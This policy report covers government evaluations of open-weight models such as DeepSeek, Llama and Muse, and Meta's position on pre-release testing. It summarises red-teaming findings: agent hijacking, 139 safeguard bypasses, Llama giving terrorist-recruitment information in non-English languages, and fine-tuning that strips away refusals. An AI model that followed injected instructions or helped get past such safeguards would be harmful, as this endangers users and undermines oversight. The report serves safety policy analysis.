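CAISI's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models show how much a tester can do on its own. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service.

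CAISI tested the version of DeepSeek's model that people download, without any filters DeepSeek might put around its own website. DeepSeek couldn't watch the tests. That would be an advantage in weapons testing, because officials could ask a downloaded model classified questions on a secure machine.

One of the DeepSeek tests covered agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI could have run the same test on a Llama model the day after its release.

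CAISI gave more detail about its method when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on cloud hardware with Nvidia H200 and B200 processors, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. It then repeated GPQA-Diamond, a test made up of difficult science questions, and matched DeepSeek's published result. This check matters when the developer isn't involved, because a faulty set-up can make a model look weaker than it is, and nobody from the company is there to point it out.

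When CAISI tested the model as an agent, it let the model process at most 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens (small pieces of text), depending on the benchmark. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that CAISI concluded V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese open-weight model, only weeks after its release on 6 November 2025. It also counted downloads from Hugging Face and found that Kimi K2 Thinking had under 5% as many in its first month as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, had in the same period. Such counts give officials a rough idea of how far a faulty model has spread, though they don't include copies shared elsewhere.

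An institute with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which CAISI did not describe doing in these tests. It can keep the original file so that another institute can repeat the work years later. With a hosted model, the developer may have changed or withdrawn the tested version by then.

### What a late test cannot do

With OpenAI's cooperation, US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested o1 for a limited period before its release on 5 December 2024. They gave OpenAI their findings before the release, so OpenAI could still have added a safeguard or postponed the launch. Once a Llama model's weights were public, it was too late for Meta to do either for that version.

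Without advance notice, an institute also starts work on the same day as everyone else, including people who want to misuse the model. It has to adapt its tests and find enough computing power. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, far more than one processor can hold in memory. A well-funded institute can do this without serious difficulty, but it takes time, and people are downloading the model while it prepares.

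The public download of Llama doesn't include the training data, earlier versions of the model or the results of Meta's own tests. An institute that wanted to check Meta's study of whether Llama 3.1 helped people plan a chemical or biological attack would have to recruit its own teams and repeat the study. With Meta's unpublished scores, it could start by looking for weaknesses in the original.

Tests run after a model's release can still be useful. Companies can use the results to decide which filters to add before they build a product on Llama, and security services can learn about new kinds of attack. The results can also influence the next release if the developer is willing to act on them. Llama 4 came out about five months after the three institutes finished their work on Llama 3.1.

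### The joint exercise on Llama 3.1 405B

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. In the weeks before, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B together, with advice from other members. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the network's account of the work, mentions no role for Meta.

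The institutes ran the exercise to learn how to test a model jointly, not to find out whether Llama was safe. They used three public benchmarks, none of which concerned weapons, hacking or safeguards, and acknowledged that two were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones. Staff met weekly to compare their choices and tried two software platforms for running the tests.

The first benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code, read the model's answers together and traced the gap to how the software picked out the final answer and how long an answer the model could write. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

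The second, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model will make something up. For this test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts.

| Institute | Maths score | Reading score | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, no examples |
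| Singapore | 96.2% after correction | 77.5% | Basic instructions, four examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% | Basic instructions, no examples |

The American testers, who had spent extra time improving their prompt, scored more than nine points higher than the British testers with the same model. In a test of dangerous abilities, a gap of that size could change the conclusion. A low score might mean that the model can't help an attacker, or that the testers didn't try hard enough to get help from it.

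Published weights made it easier to investigate such differences, because each institute could test the model independently and then compare results. But the network warned that results can also depend on the exact version, the hardware, and whether the tester has compressed the model to save memory.

Only the US institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with less training material, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute gave the model examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, so the test may have understated what the model could do in other languages.

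The network ran a second exercise in February 2025 and later a third, on AI agents. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the third covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats, which are much closer to the risks the institutes were founded to study.

### The Arlington exercise and its unpublished report

In spring 2024 NIST's Information Technology Laboratory started the Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The law firm Mintz (2024) reported that its pilot invited developers to submit language models for general testing, red-teaming and large field tests, so developers could choose whether to take part.

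*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the red-teaming from the organisers' side. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs AI evaluations, enrolled 457 people for an online round in September and October 2024. Participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel adviser to invent facts and a film guide to reveal spoilers. The organisers then invited the 30 highest scorers to an in-person event at a security conference on 24–26 October.

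At the conference, two teams attacked products that four companies had applied to enter. They looked for six kinds of risk and had to judge whether AI 600-1, NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, was useful for this sort of testing.

Kennedy and colleagues don't name the products, and call the government partner for the in-person event only "undisclosed". Llama's involvement became public through a WIRED article, which The Decoder summarises in *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The summary places the event within the ARIA programme and lists the targets as Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, a video avatar generator from Synthesia and a security system from Robust Intelligence. It gives the number of researchers as about 40, which may include people other than the 30 invited red-teamers.

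Meta probably took part willingly. Model owners had to apply, and The Decoder reports that company representatives attended. In the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, a participant describes meeting engineers from Meta and staff from NIST and the White House. None of these accounts states outright that Meta submitted Llama, and none gives the version. But the organisers call the targets of their exercises "production models", so the Llama tested was almost certainly one that people could already download.

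The teams found 139 new ways around the safeguards of the four systems. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. They also got other systems to reveal personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks. It isn't clear how many of the 139 methods worked on Llama, or how many attempts failed, so the total is a poor measure of how weak Llama's safeguards were. The language problem is more informative because it fits Meta's finding that mixing languages could get harmful answers from Llama 3.1.

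The organisers completed a report, but it never came out. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED it was held back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The evidence for a political motive is anonymous and secondhand, but the delay is not in dispute. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for much the same kind of red-teaming.

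Company representatives attended, so Meta could have learned about the problems in Llama even if the findings stayed private, but the businesses and individuals running their own copies would have known only if someone told them. Keeping such findings private does more harm with an open-weight model because these users, not Meta, are responsible for adding filters.

### Singapore's multilingual challenge

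Singapore published much more. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised a red-teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence to look for cultural stereotypes in four language models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) lists them as Llama 3.1 70B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, AI Singapore's model for South-East Asian languages. The instructions for participants list the smaller Llama 3.2-1B, but the testing used Llama 3.1 70B, according to a footnote.

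Meta participated in this exercise. IMDA refers to "agreements from model companies" and thanks Meta by name, and a Straits Times article carried by Magzter says the companies had answered an open call. Neither source explains what Meta did beyond agreeing. Claude, a hosted model, went through the same tests, so the exercise did not require access to Llama's weights.

In early November 2024, 54 experts in language, culture and society from nine Asian countries came to Singapore to test four models in English and in their own languages. Codenames hid which model was which. Each country's experts tested three of the four, chosen partly by which languages the models supported. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part in an online round.

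The experts had to behave like ordinary users and avoid hacking tricks. In one successful prompt, a user asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, with suitable names. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, matching local stereotypes. IMDA does not identify the model.

Participants flagged answers that they considered biased, and trained reviewers then decided whether they agreed.

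| Round | Answers flagged | Confirmed by reviewers | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

These percentages cover only answers that participants had already picked out because they looked bad, so they do not mean that the models gave biased answers half or two-thirds of the time. IMDA at one point mistakenly describes a figure from the English round as a share of all prompts.

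IMDA took the higher figure for regional languages as a sign that safeguards might be weaker outside English. This is plausible and agrees with what the teams in Arlington found. But the participants were also better at some languages than others, and reviewers in different countries may have applied different standards. IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* (2025) notes that for some countries, harmful answers were easier to get in English.

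Participants needed only one prompt for 86.1% of the confirmed answers from the in-person round. The scoring encouraged this by awarding three points for success on the first prompt and one for success on the third. Some prompts also forced the model to choose between two groups, and IMDA acknowledged that the model might simply have picked the first one mentioned.

IMDA published no results for individual models, and a ranking would have meant little because participants put different prompts to each one. The challenge is good evidence that ordinary questions could draw stereotypes from this group of models, but it can't show whether Llama was better or worse than the others. Singapore ran the challenge again in 2026, this time on leaks of private data from AI applications, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

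### Llama 4 and the open-weight Muse models

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek did not include Llama 4, though Llama 4 had been public for about six months and would have been a natural comparison. The American models it did include were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4 and gpt-oss, which is open-weight.

That evaluation was handled very differently from the Arlington report. NIST announced it with a statement from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the US government has an obvious reason to publicise faults in a foreign rival's model more readily than faults in an American one. An institute can test whatever it likes once weights are published, but its superiors can still withhold the results.

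The UK institute also found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber abilities, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. As it shrinks, testers have less time to learn about a dangerous ability from hosted models before it appears in one that anyone can download. These figures describe open-weight models as a group and don't show how a particular Llama or Muse model performed.

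American policy at first left open-weight models to be tested after release. The same newsletter reports that the June 2026 executive order's voluntary framework for pre-release access initially exempted them. On 12 August, two days after Meta released Muse Glimmer, WIRED reported that the White House planned to include open-weight models once they reached the level of the leading closed ones. Muse Spark Open came out two months later.

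Fully retraining a model as large as Muse Spark Open would be expensive, but criminals with less money could try cheaper methods that adjust only a small part of it. An institute testing the model's safeguards could start with those methods. If they easily removed the safety training, Meta would have a reason to change its next release, and people running the current model would know not to rely on that training.

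## Meta's case on testing open weights, the objections and whether the case changed

Meta has argued against rules that would stop it publishing weights or force it to hand models over, and later against anything that would hold up a release. It has seldom argued in public against letting a government examine its models, so readers must infer its position on testing from those other arguments.

Meta (2024) made its fullest case in comments sent that March to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that was advising President Biden on open weights. Mark Zuckerberg published a shorter and more combative case, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on 23 July 2024, the day Llama 3.1 came out. He returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*.

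### Scrutiny by everyone

Meta's main safety argument in 2024 was that a published model gets far more scrutiny than a company's own staff could give it. Meta told NTIA that regulators, academics and hobbyists can all probe such a model, and that their findings lead to fixes. When NTIA asked how anyone could test or verify a model's weights, Meta answered that responsible open release was "the best means" because it makes the weights available to examine. In July, Zuckerberg also wrote that anyone could test an open model for themselves.

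Meta gave examples to support this, but they mostly show that scrutiny improved the next model. Developers who used Llama 2 reported bugs and suggested dozens of improvements, which led to changes in the following generation. Researchers found ways to trick BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot, into remembering misinformation. Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant, but anyone still running BlenderBot 2 kept the flaw.

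Meta also credited the open-source community with finding and fixing four security flaws: Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown. These examples are awkward for Meta's argument. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for about two years before anyone reported it, and Shellshock was in the Bash command-line program for about 25 years. Spectre and Meltdown are processor flaws that outside researchers found without the manufacturers' designs.

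Another advantage of software over open weights is that administrators can install a patch once someone finds a hole, as they do with OpenSSL. Meta acknowledged that the developer of an open model "can't issue patches (unlike for traditional software)". It also knew of no way to regain control of published weights that would work against a determined and well-resourced actor. Meta said its approach therefore relied on assessing models before release, as well as on what the community found afterwards.

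That is a good argument for outside testing before release, although Meta used it to explain its own procedures. Meta also told NTIA that some tests require only a normal user's access, but that testers can do "deeper and more reliable analysis" with the weights, particularly when they are imitating a hostile state that might obtain them.

Others have gone further in Meta's defense, claiming that government institutes don't need early access to Llama because they can download the open weights like anyone else. Meta came close to this argument when it called open release the best way to test weights. But it did not tell NTIA that institutes had no use for early access, and Nick Clegg did not make the argument in the remarks Politico quoted that April. Downloading the weights works for research after release, but it comes too late for tests meant to help decide whether to release the model.

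### Risk compared with what is already available

Meta asked NTIA to judge open models by their "marginal risk", meaning how much danger they add to what people could already do with older technology or closed models. Meta took this approach from researchers including Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani. Meta's example was phishing. Criminals wrote deceptive emails long before language models existed, and defences such as a second login step work no matter who or what wrote the email. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in July 2024, saying a model should count as harmful only if it gives more help than someone could quickly get from a search engine.

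Marginal risk is a sensible standard, because it would be unreasonable to hold back a model for repeating what is in a school textbook. But somebody has to measure the added risk, and for open weights they have to do it before release if the result is going to affect the decision. Marginal risk is therefore a way of interpreting a test result, not a reason for a company to avoid the test.

A company can also choose a baseline that makes its model look safer. If a developer compares each new model with the best open model already available, every release could pass because it adds only a little to what an attacker can do, yet the total after ten releases could be large. Comparing each model with web search alone avoids this problem, and Meta did that in its weapons study of Llama 3.1.

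The comparison with closed models is more contentious. Meta argued that closed models are not necessarily safer, because users can get around the safeguards, and thieves can steal the weights or careless staff can leak them. Later that year, British testers found some evidence for this when the hosted Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with most of their harmful requests.

However, Anthropic could watch for such attacks and block them afterwards. A fair comparison would test a closed model, with its filters and monitoring in place, against an open model after someone has removed its refusals. The tester would need access to both. Government institutes that already receive closed models before release are among the few well placed to do this.

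NTIA partly sided with Meta. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, recommended that the government not immediately restrict open weights in the largest systems and that it develop ways to monitor their risks. It also recommended encouraging standards and, "if appropriate", compelling audits and disclosures. The agency agreed that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but it did not accept that companies alone should decide what evidence to collect.

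The marginal-risk argument has become harder for Meta to defend as its models have improved. Meta's weapons-risk tests were reassuring for Llama 3.1 but not for Muse Spark without safeguards.

### One institute or many

Clegg's objection to "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction reflected a position Meta had taken in its comments to NTIA a few weeks earlier. Meta had asked the US government to speed up the US institute's work and promote cooperation with its counterparts abroad. It suggested a memorandum of understanding between the institutes to set common standards and "avoid duplication of efforts".

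Meta quickly got much of what it wanted. On 1 April 2024, days after the comments, the British and American governments signed a memorandum under which their institutes would align their methods, share information and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The two governments had therefore already agreed on a way to reduce duplication when Clegg complained about it later that month.

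Meta still had a reasonable point that, in the longer run, testing by many governments could delay releases. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with ten members. If each wanted three weeks with every new model and they took turns, a release would wait more than six months. Nobody proposed that, and the institutes' joint exercises suggest that one or two could lead a test while the others contribute questions. Sharing has limits, since American officials might not pass on classified findings, and a British test could catch something the American one missed.

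The weakness in Meta's case is that dealing mainly with one government should have made an agreement with it easier to reach. Yet more than two years after Clegg named the US institute as Meta's main contact, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) still described Meta as the last holdout.

Meta also took a firmer position on foreign governments in its comments to NTIA. It asked the US government to protect American companies from "mandatory government access to foundation model artifacts" abroad, which would cover demands for weights or training data. The UK institute had no power to make such a demand, so the objection did not apply to its requests. Meta may have worried that a voluntary arrangement in one country would become the model for a compulsory one in another, but it didn't say so explicitly.

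### Slow tests with unclear consequences

A month after AI companies questioned the length and consequences of the British tests, Meta made a related complaint to NTIA in its own name. The company said it was "premature to require specific measurements and benchmarks" because researchers had not agreed on how to measure many of the risks. Such requirements, it argued, would leave companies relying on numbers that were unreliable and soon out of date.

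The gap between the institutes' reading scores for Llama 3.1 that autumn partly supports this. A company could reasonably fear having to postpone a launch because of how a tester had written a prompt. But an unreliable method is a reason to give testers more time and better access, and to let the developer check their work. A bad result also could not stop a launch, because the developer still decided whether to release the model.

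Meta also disputed how governments choose which models to test. It argued that the computing power used in training was not a useful guide to risk over time, because smaller fine-tuned models could become just as dangerous. Meta was probably right about the long-term trend, but an institute that accepted its argument would test more models, including small ones that Meta might consider harmless.

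Meta's weakest argument is about cost. It called red-teaming "a costly undertaking" and cited an estimate that a penetration test of a computer network costs $10,000 to $85,000 and takes several weeks. In the same comments, Meta also cited estimates that training a single next-generation model would soon cost more than $1 billion. Even a test that cost a hundred times as much as the one Meta cited would be less than 1% of that, and a government institute pays its own staff.

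Delay is a more serious objection, and by 2026 it had become Zuckerberg's main one. He wrote in the August essay that even a two-month advantage over competitors is "incredibly valuable", and that any policy that delays American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk. He did not want "a rigid process and review timeline" that applied in every case. He was probably referring to the review period of up to 30 days in the June executive order, although he did not name the order.

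For a hosted model, that is a real trade-off. The argument is harder to follow for open weights, because a Chinese laboratory can download the model and start learning from it the day it comes out. Publishing the weights gives away more of a lead than a month's review would. Zuckerberg's argument is stronger when applied to adoption, since developers around the world may build on a Chinese open model and stay with it if it arrives first. It is unclear how much a month matters there. Meta itself took more than nine weeks to publish Muse Spark Open after announcing its plans. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) had reported that Meta promised the release in "the next few weeks".

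### A flaw found on day 10

A hypothetical case shows why the date of a test matters much more for open weights. Suppose a developer gives a government institute 30 days with a finished large model before launch. On day 10, testers find that after they train away its refusals, the model can reliably correct the mistakes that usually stop an amateur from making a chemical weapon. Now suppose the institute gets no early access and makes the same discovery ten days after launch.

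| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 of a 30-day review | Add filters and account monitoring, limit the subject to vetted chemists, retest, and perhaps launch on time | Change what the model itself can do and retest, or postpone the release, offer the model only as a hosted service, or cancel it |
| Ten days after release | Block the subject or withdraw the model the same day, and search the logs for people who asked | Publish a corrected version, warn users, and ask websites and cloud companies to remove the old files |
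| What the developer can no longer undo | Answers people received during the ten days | Every copy anyone has kept |

If the model is hosted, an early finding is mostly an engineering problem. The developer has 20 days left to train a filter on the kinds of question the testers used, and the institute can spend the last week trying to get past it. If the filter isn't good enough on day 30, the developer can launch with the subject blocked entirely and relax the block later. The institute's work would still be useful after launch, because the developer could stop the model from giving that help within hours and might be able to tell from its logs whether anybody had asked for it.

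A filter would do almost nothing for the open model, because the user decides whether to run the filter. The developer would have to reduce the model's knowledge of the subject, either by retraining it without the relevant material or through further training meant to remove that knowledge. It would then have to check that a few days of fine-tuning do not restore the knowledge. Retraining a very large model can take months, so 20 days may well not be enough. The developer could still keep the dangerous version private, but only before launch day.

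After ten days, the developer could not recall the copies. If people downloaded the model as fast as they downloaded one version of Muse Glimmer, there would be about 45,000 downloads by then, and new models usually attract the most interest at the start. The number of people would be smaller, since one company may download the same file hundreds of times, and nearly all of them would have no interest in weapons. But the developer would not know who had the files. Releasing a corrected version would help users who want to be safe, but it would not stop anyone from using the old one.

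The example also shows why a test of open weights has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. Suppose the finished model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests, but only 3 after a day of fine-tuning. For a hosted model, the first figure is more useful, because an attacker has to get past the refusals and each failed attempt gives the developer a chance to notice. For open weights, the second figure is more useful, because a determined attacker can fine-tune the model to remove the refusals before using it.

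Meta acknowledged to NTIA in 2024 that a skilled and well-resourced developer might remove the guardrails built into an open model, and that every model provider should plan for bad actors getting hold of its weights. Other developers already give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, so the kind of test needed to address this risk exists. The ordinary version is also worth testing, because most users will never fine-tune a model and its refusals protect them from accidental harm.

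### From the 2025 policy submission to the European code

In March 2025 companies sent the Trump administration their suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* found that Meta spent most of its submission defending open models and never used the word "safety". Meta warned that export controls on open models would take America out of the race with China and let companies like DeepSeek set the standard the world builds on.

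A year earlier, Meta had asked the government to fund the US AI Safety Institute properly and called the institute's work on outside validation "so important". It had also warned then about losing ground to foreign models, so the China argument was not new, but much of the safety argument around it had gone. The word count is a crude measure, and Meta was writing for an administration whose vice-president had just dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". OpenAI and Google used the word once each. Even so, Meta no longer emphasised the body that would have tested its models.

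Anthropic used the same consultation to ask for government testing of open models. Its staff had found that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious. Anthropic did not think R1 was itself a national security danger, but it argued that the government needed to be able to "rapidly evaluate" future models released onto the open internet, whether "foreign or domestic". Domestic models would include Llama and, in 2026, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open.

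Anthropic was asking for government capacity to test models, not for a duty on developers to submit them early. The wording fits a test soon after release, which is the only kind a Chinese company's model is likely to get. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it sells hosted models and competes with free ones. This does not make its argument wrong. The worked example suggests that if the government tested an American open model only after release, it would give up the one advantage it has with American models but not foreign ones, which is that it can ask to test them before release.

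By August 2026 the gap between the companies had widened. The Los Angeles Times' *Zuckerberg lays out Meta’s new vision for AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI believe advanced AI is too dangerous to release for download and that companies should develop and release it in a controlled way. A developer with this view would probably consider testing necessary but not sufficient for a capable open model.

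On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gave Meta a chance to agree in writing to outside testing. Companies can use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, as well as their own staff. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process, or if they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator.

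A private firm like Apollo Research could qualify as the evaluator, because the code does not require a government body. Under the code, companies should also give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company that publishes its weights already does part of this.

Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor as Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July that Meta would not sign the code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote. He objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He did not mention outside evaluators in his short statement, and the code also has chapters on transparency and copyright, so one cannot conclude that Meta refused because of the testing.

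Meta could have accepted the testing and refused the rest of the code by signing only the safety and security chapter, as Elon Musk's xAI did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, while Meta signed none of it. The AI Act still requires Meta to evaluate any model the law classes as posing systemic risk, but the company has to find its own way to show that it has done so.

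Meta turned down a written commitment to independent evaluation that its main American competitors accepted. The refusal was consistent with its 2024 comments, in which it criticised the European Union for trying to "regulate first and understand later".

### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

Twelve days after Kaplan's announcement, Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence", by which he meant a very capable AI assistant for every individual. He cited the risks of superintelligence and wrote that Meta had to be careful about what it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). He sounded less confident than he had in his 2024 essay.

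Asked on an earnings call whether his thinking had changed, Zuckerberg said it had not "particularly changed" and that Meta had always kept some models closed, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*. He also said that some new models were too large for most people to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors, and that safety concerns would grow as AI approached superintelligence.

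The record supports him on the first point. In 2024 Meta had told NTIA that it was "not dogmatic" about openness. For Audiobox, which generates speech and could help people impersonate someone's voice, it had published only a demonstration and a paper, and had let a small group of researchers use the model. It had not released a system that reconstructs images from brain activity. It had also suggested that it might be right to give researchers some highly advanced models first, to allow time to understand the risks, which is close to describing pre-deployment testing. Meta had also reserved the right to keep a model closed for business reasons.

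Muse Spark was still a large change in practice, because Llama had been Meta's flagship and Meta had published the weights of each main version. Safety may have been part of the reason Meta kept Llama's successor hosted, since Meta had rated it high-risk before safeguards, but the business reasons are easier to document. Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* reports that Meta had decided to build models it could keep proprietary and charge for.

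Zuckerberg did not mention safety either when he explained the pause in August 2026. He wrote that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Muse, was "up and running". On this account, the pause had more to do with reorganising a research group than with a judgement that open weights needed more testing.

### The essay of August 2026

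The essay came five days after Meta disclosed the Muse Spark 1.1 breach, and Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted the timing in the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. The essay probably wasn't a response to the disclosure, because Zuckerberg (2026) had published an opinion piece with almost the same title, *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July.

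Its central claim is that safety comes from a balance of power. Zuckerberg argued that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their systems and the world would be more secure. On this view, the most dangerous thing a laboratory can do is train a powerful model and not release it. He noted that Hugging Face had relied on open models to repair weaknesses during a security incident that summer.

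This reverses the usual case for pre-release testing, because every week a model spends in review is a week defenders go without it. The argument works best for cybersecurity, where a tool that finds a security flaw can help fix it. It is much less convincing for organizations that are slow to fix flaws, such as a hospital running old software, and for biology, where a cure may take years longer to develop than an attack.

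Zuckerberg treated biological and chemical weapons with what he called "additional humility". He wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, and that governments should concentrate on controlling physical materials. If harmful examples began to appear, he wrote, "then we should adjust our strategy". Meta can adjust a model it hosts but not an open model it has already published, so waiting for harmful examples means accepting whatever the published models can do.

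He did make two proposals that went beyond Meta's earlier texts. Under the first, leading laboratories would give the government "intermediate training checkpoints", copies of a model saved partway through training, and lend it technical staff. Officials could start using and reviewing a model months before it was finished, and the staff could help them repair power grids or other critical systems before the public got the same abilities.

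This can give the developer more time to fix problems than a 30-day review. In the worked example, if a tester found the weapons problem during training, the developer might have enough time to remove the relevant material. That would be especially valuable for open weights because late repairs are so difficult. But a checkpoint is an unfinished model. Later training can add abilities or weaken a refusal, and distillation, the method Fortune says Meta used for Muse Glimmer, produces a different model. Someone would still have to test the version that Meta published.

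Zuckerberg's proposal would also give the government no say over the release. He presented early access as a way to strengthen national security "without restricting or delaying" the public's access to a model. He said more time might be worthwhile if American companies were well ahead, but did not say who would decide that. He was writing about the American government and did not mention the UK institute. He said laboratories should provide early access, but did not say that Meta had started doing so.

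Zuckerberg wrote that he should not be the sole decision-maker on how Meta deploys superintelligence. His second proposal would therefore give Meta's independent board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) also reported.

This is an improvement on the process for the first Muse Spark, in which the executive in charge of building the model also helped judge its risks. A board can ask why a test is missing, and directors have legal duties that a product team does not. But they are Meta's own directors, and Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect them. The board's role is to approve criteria and review releases against them, which is weaker than an explicit power to block a launch. It would presumably rely on reports from Meta's staff unless it hired its own testers, so a government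 test would be more useful to the board now that it has this role.

| | Meta's comments, March 2024 | Zuckerberg's essay, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for open weights | Wide scrutiny, innovation and American leadership | Preventing a concentration of power, and American leadership |
| The government's role | Help set common standards and fund the US institute | Receive unfinished models and technical staff |
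| Purpose of early access | Time for researchers to understand some advanced models | Repairing critical systems before the public gets the model |
| Delay | May be appropriate for some very advanced models | Risky even at a month, though sometimes worthwhile |
| Who decides on release | The developer, case by case | Meta, using criteria its board approves |

Meta's argument had moved towards government access and away from accepting delay. Its practice is harder to characterise, because it had stopped publishing its flagship's weights but by October was publishing weights again with Muse Spark Open. That model was the first obvious chance to try the August proposals, but Meta based it on version 1.2, which was too far along for the government to see much of its training.
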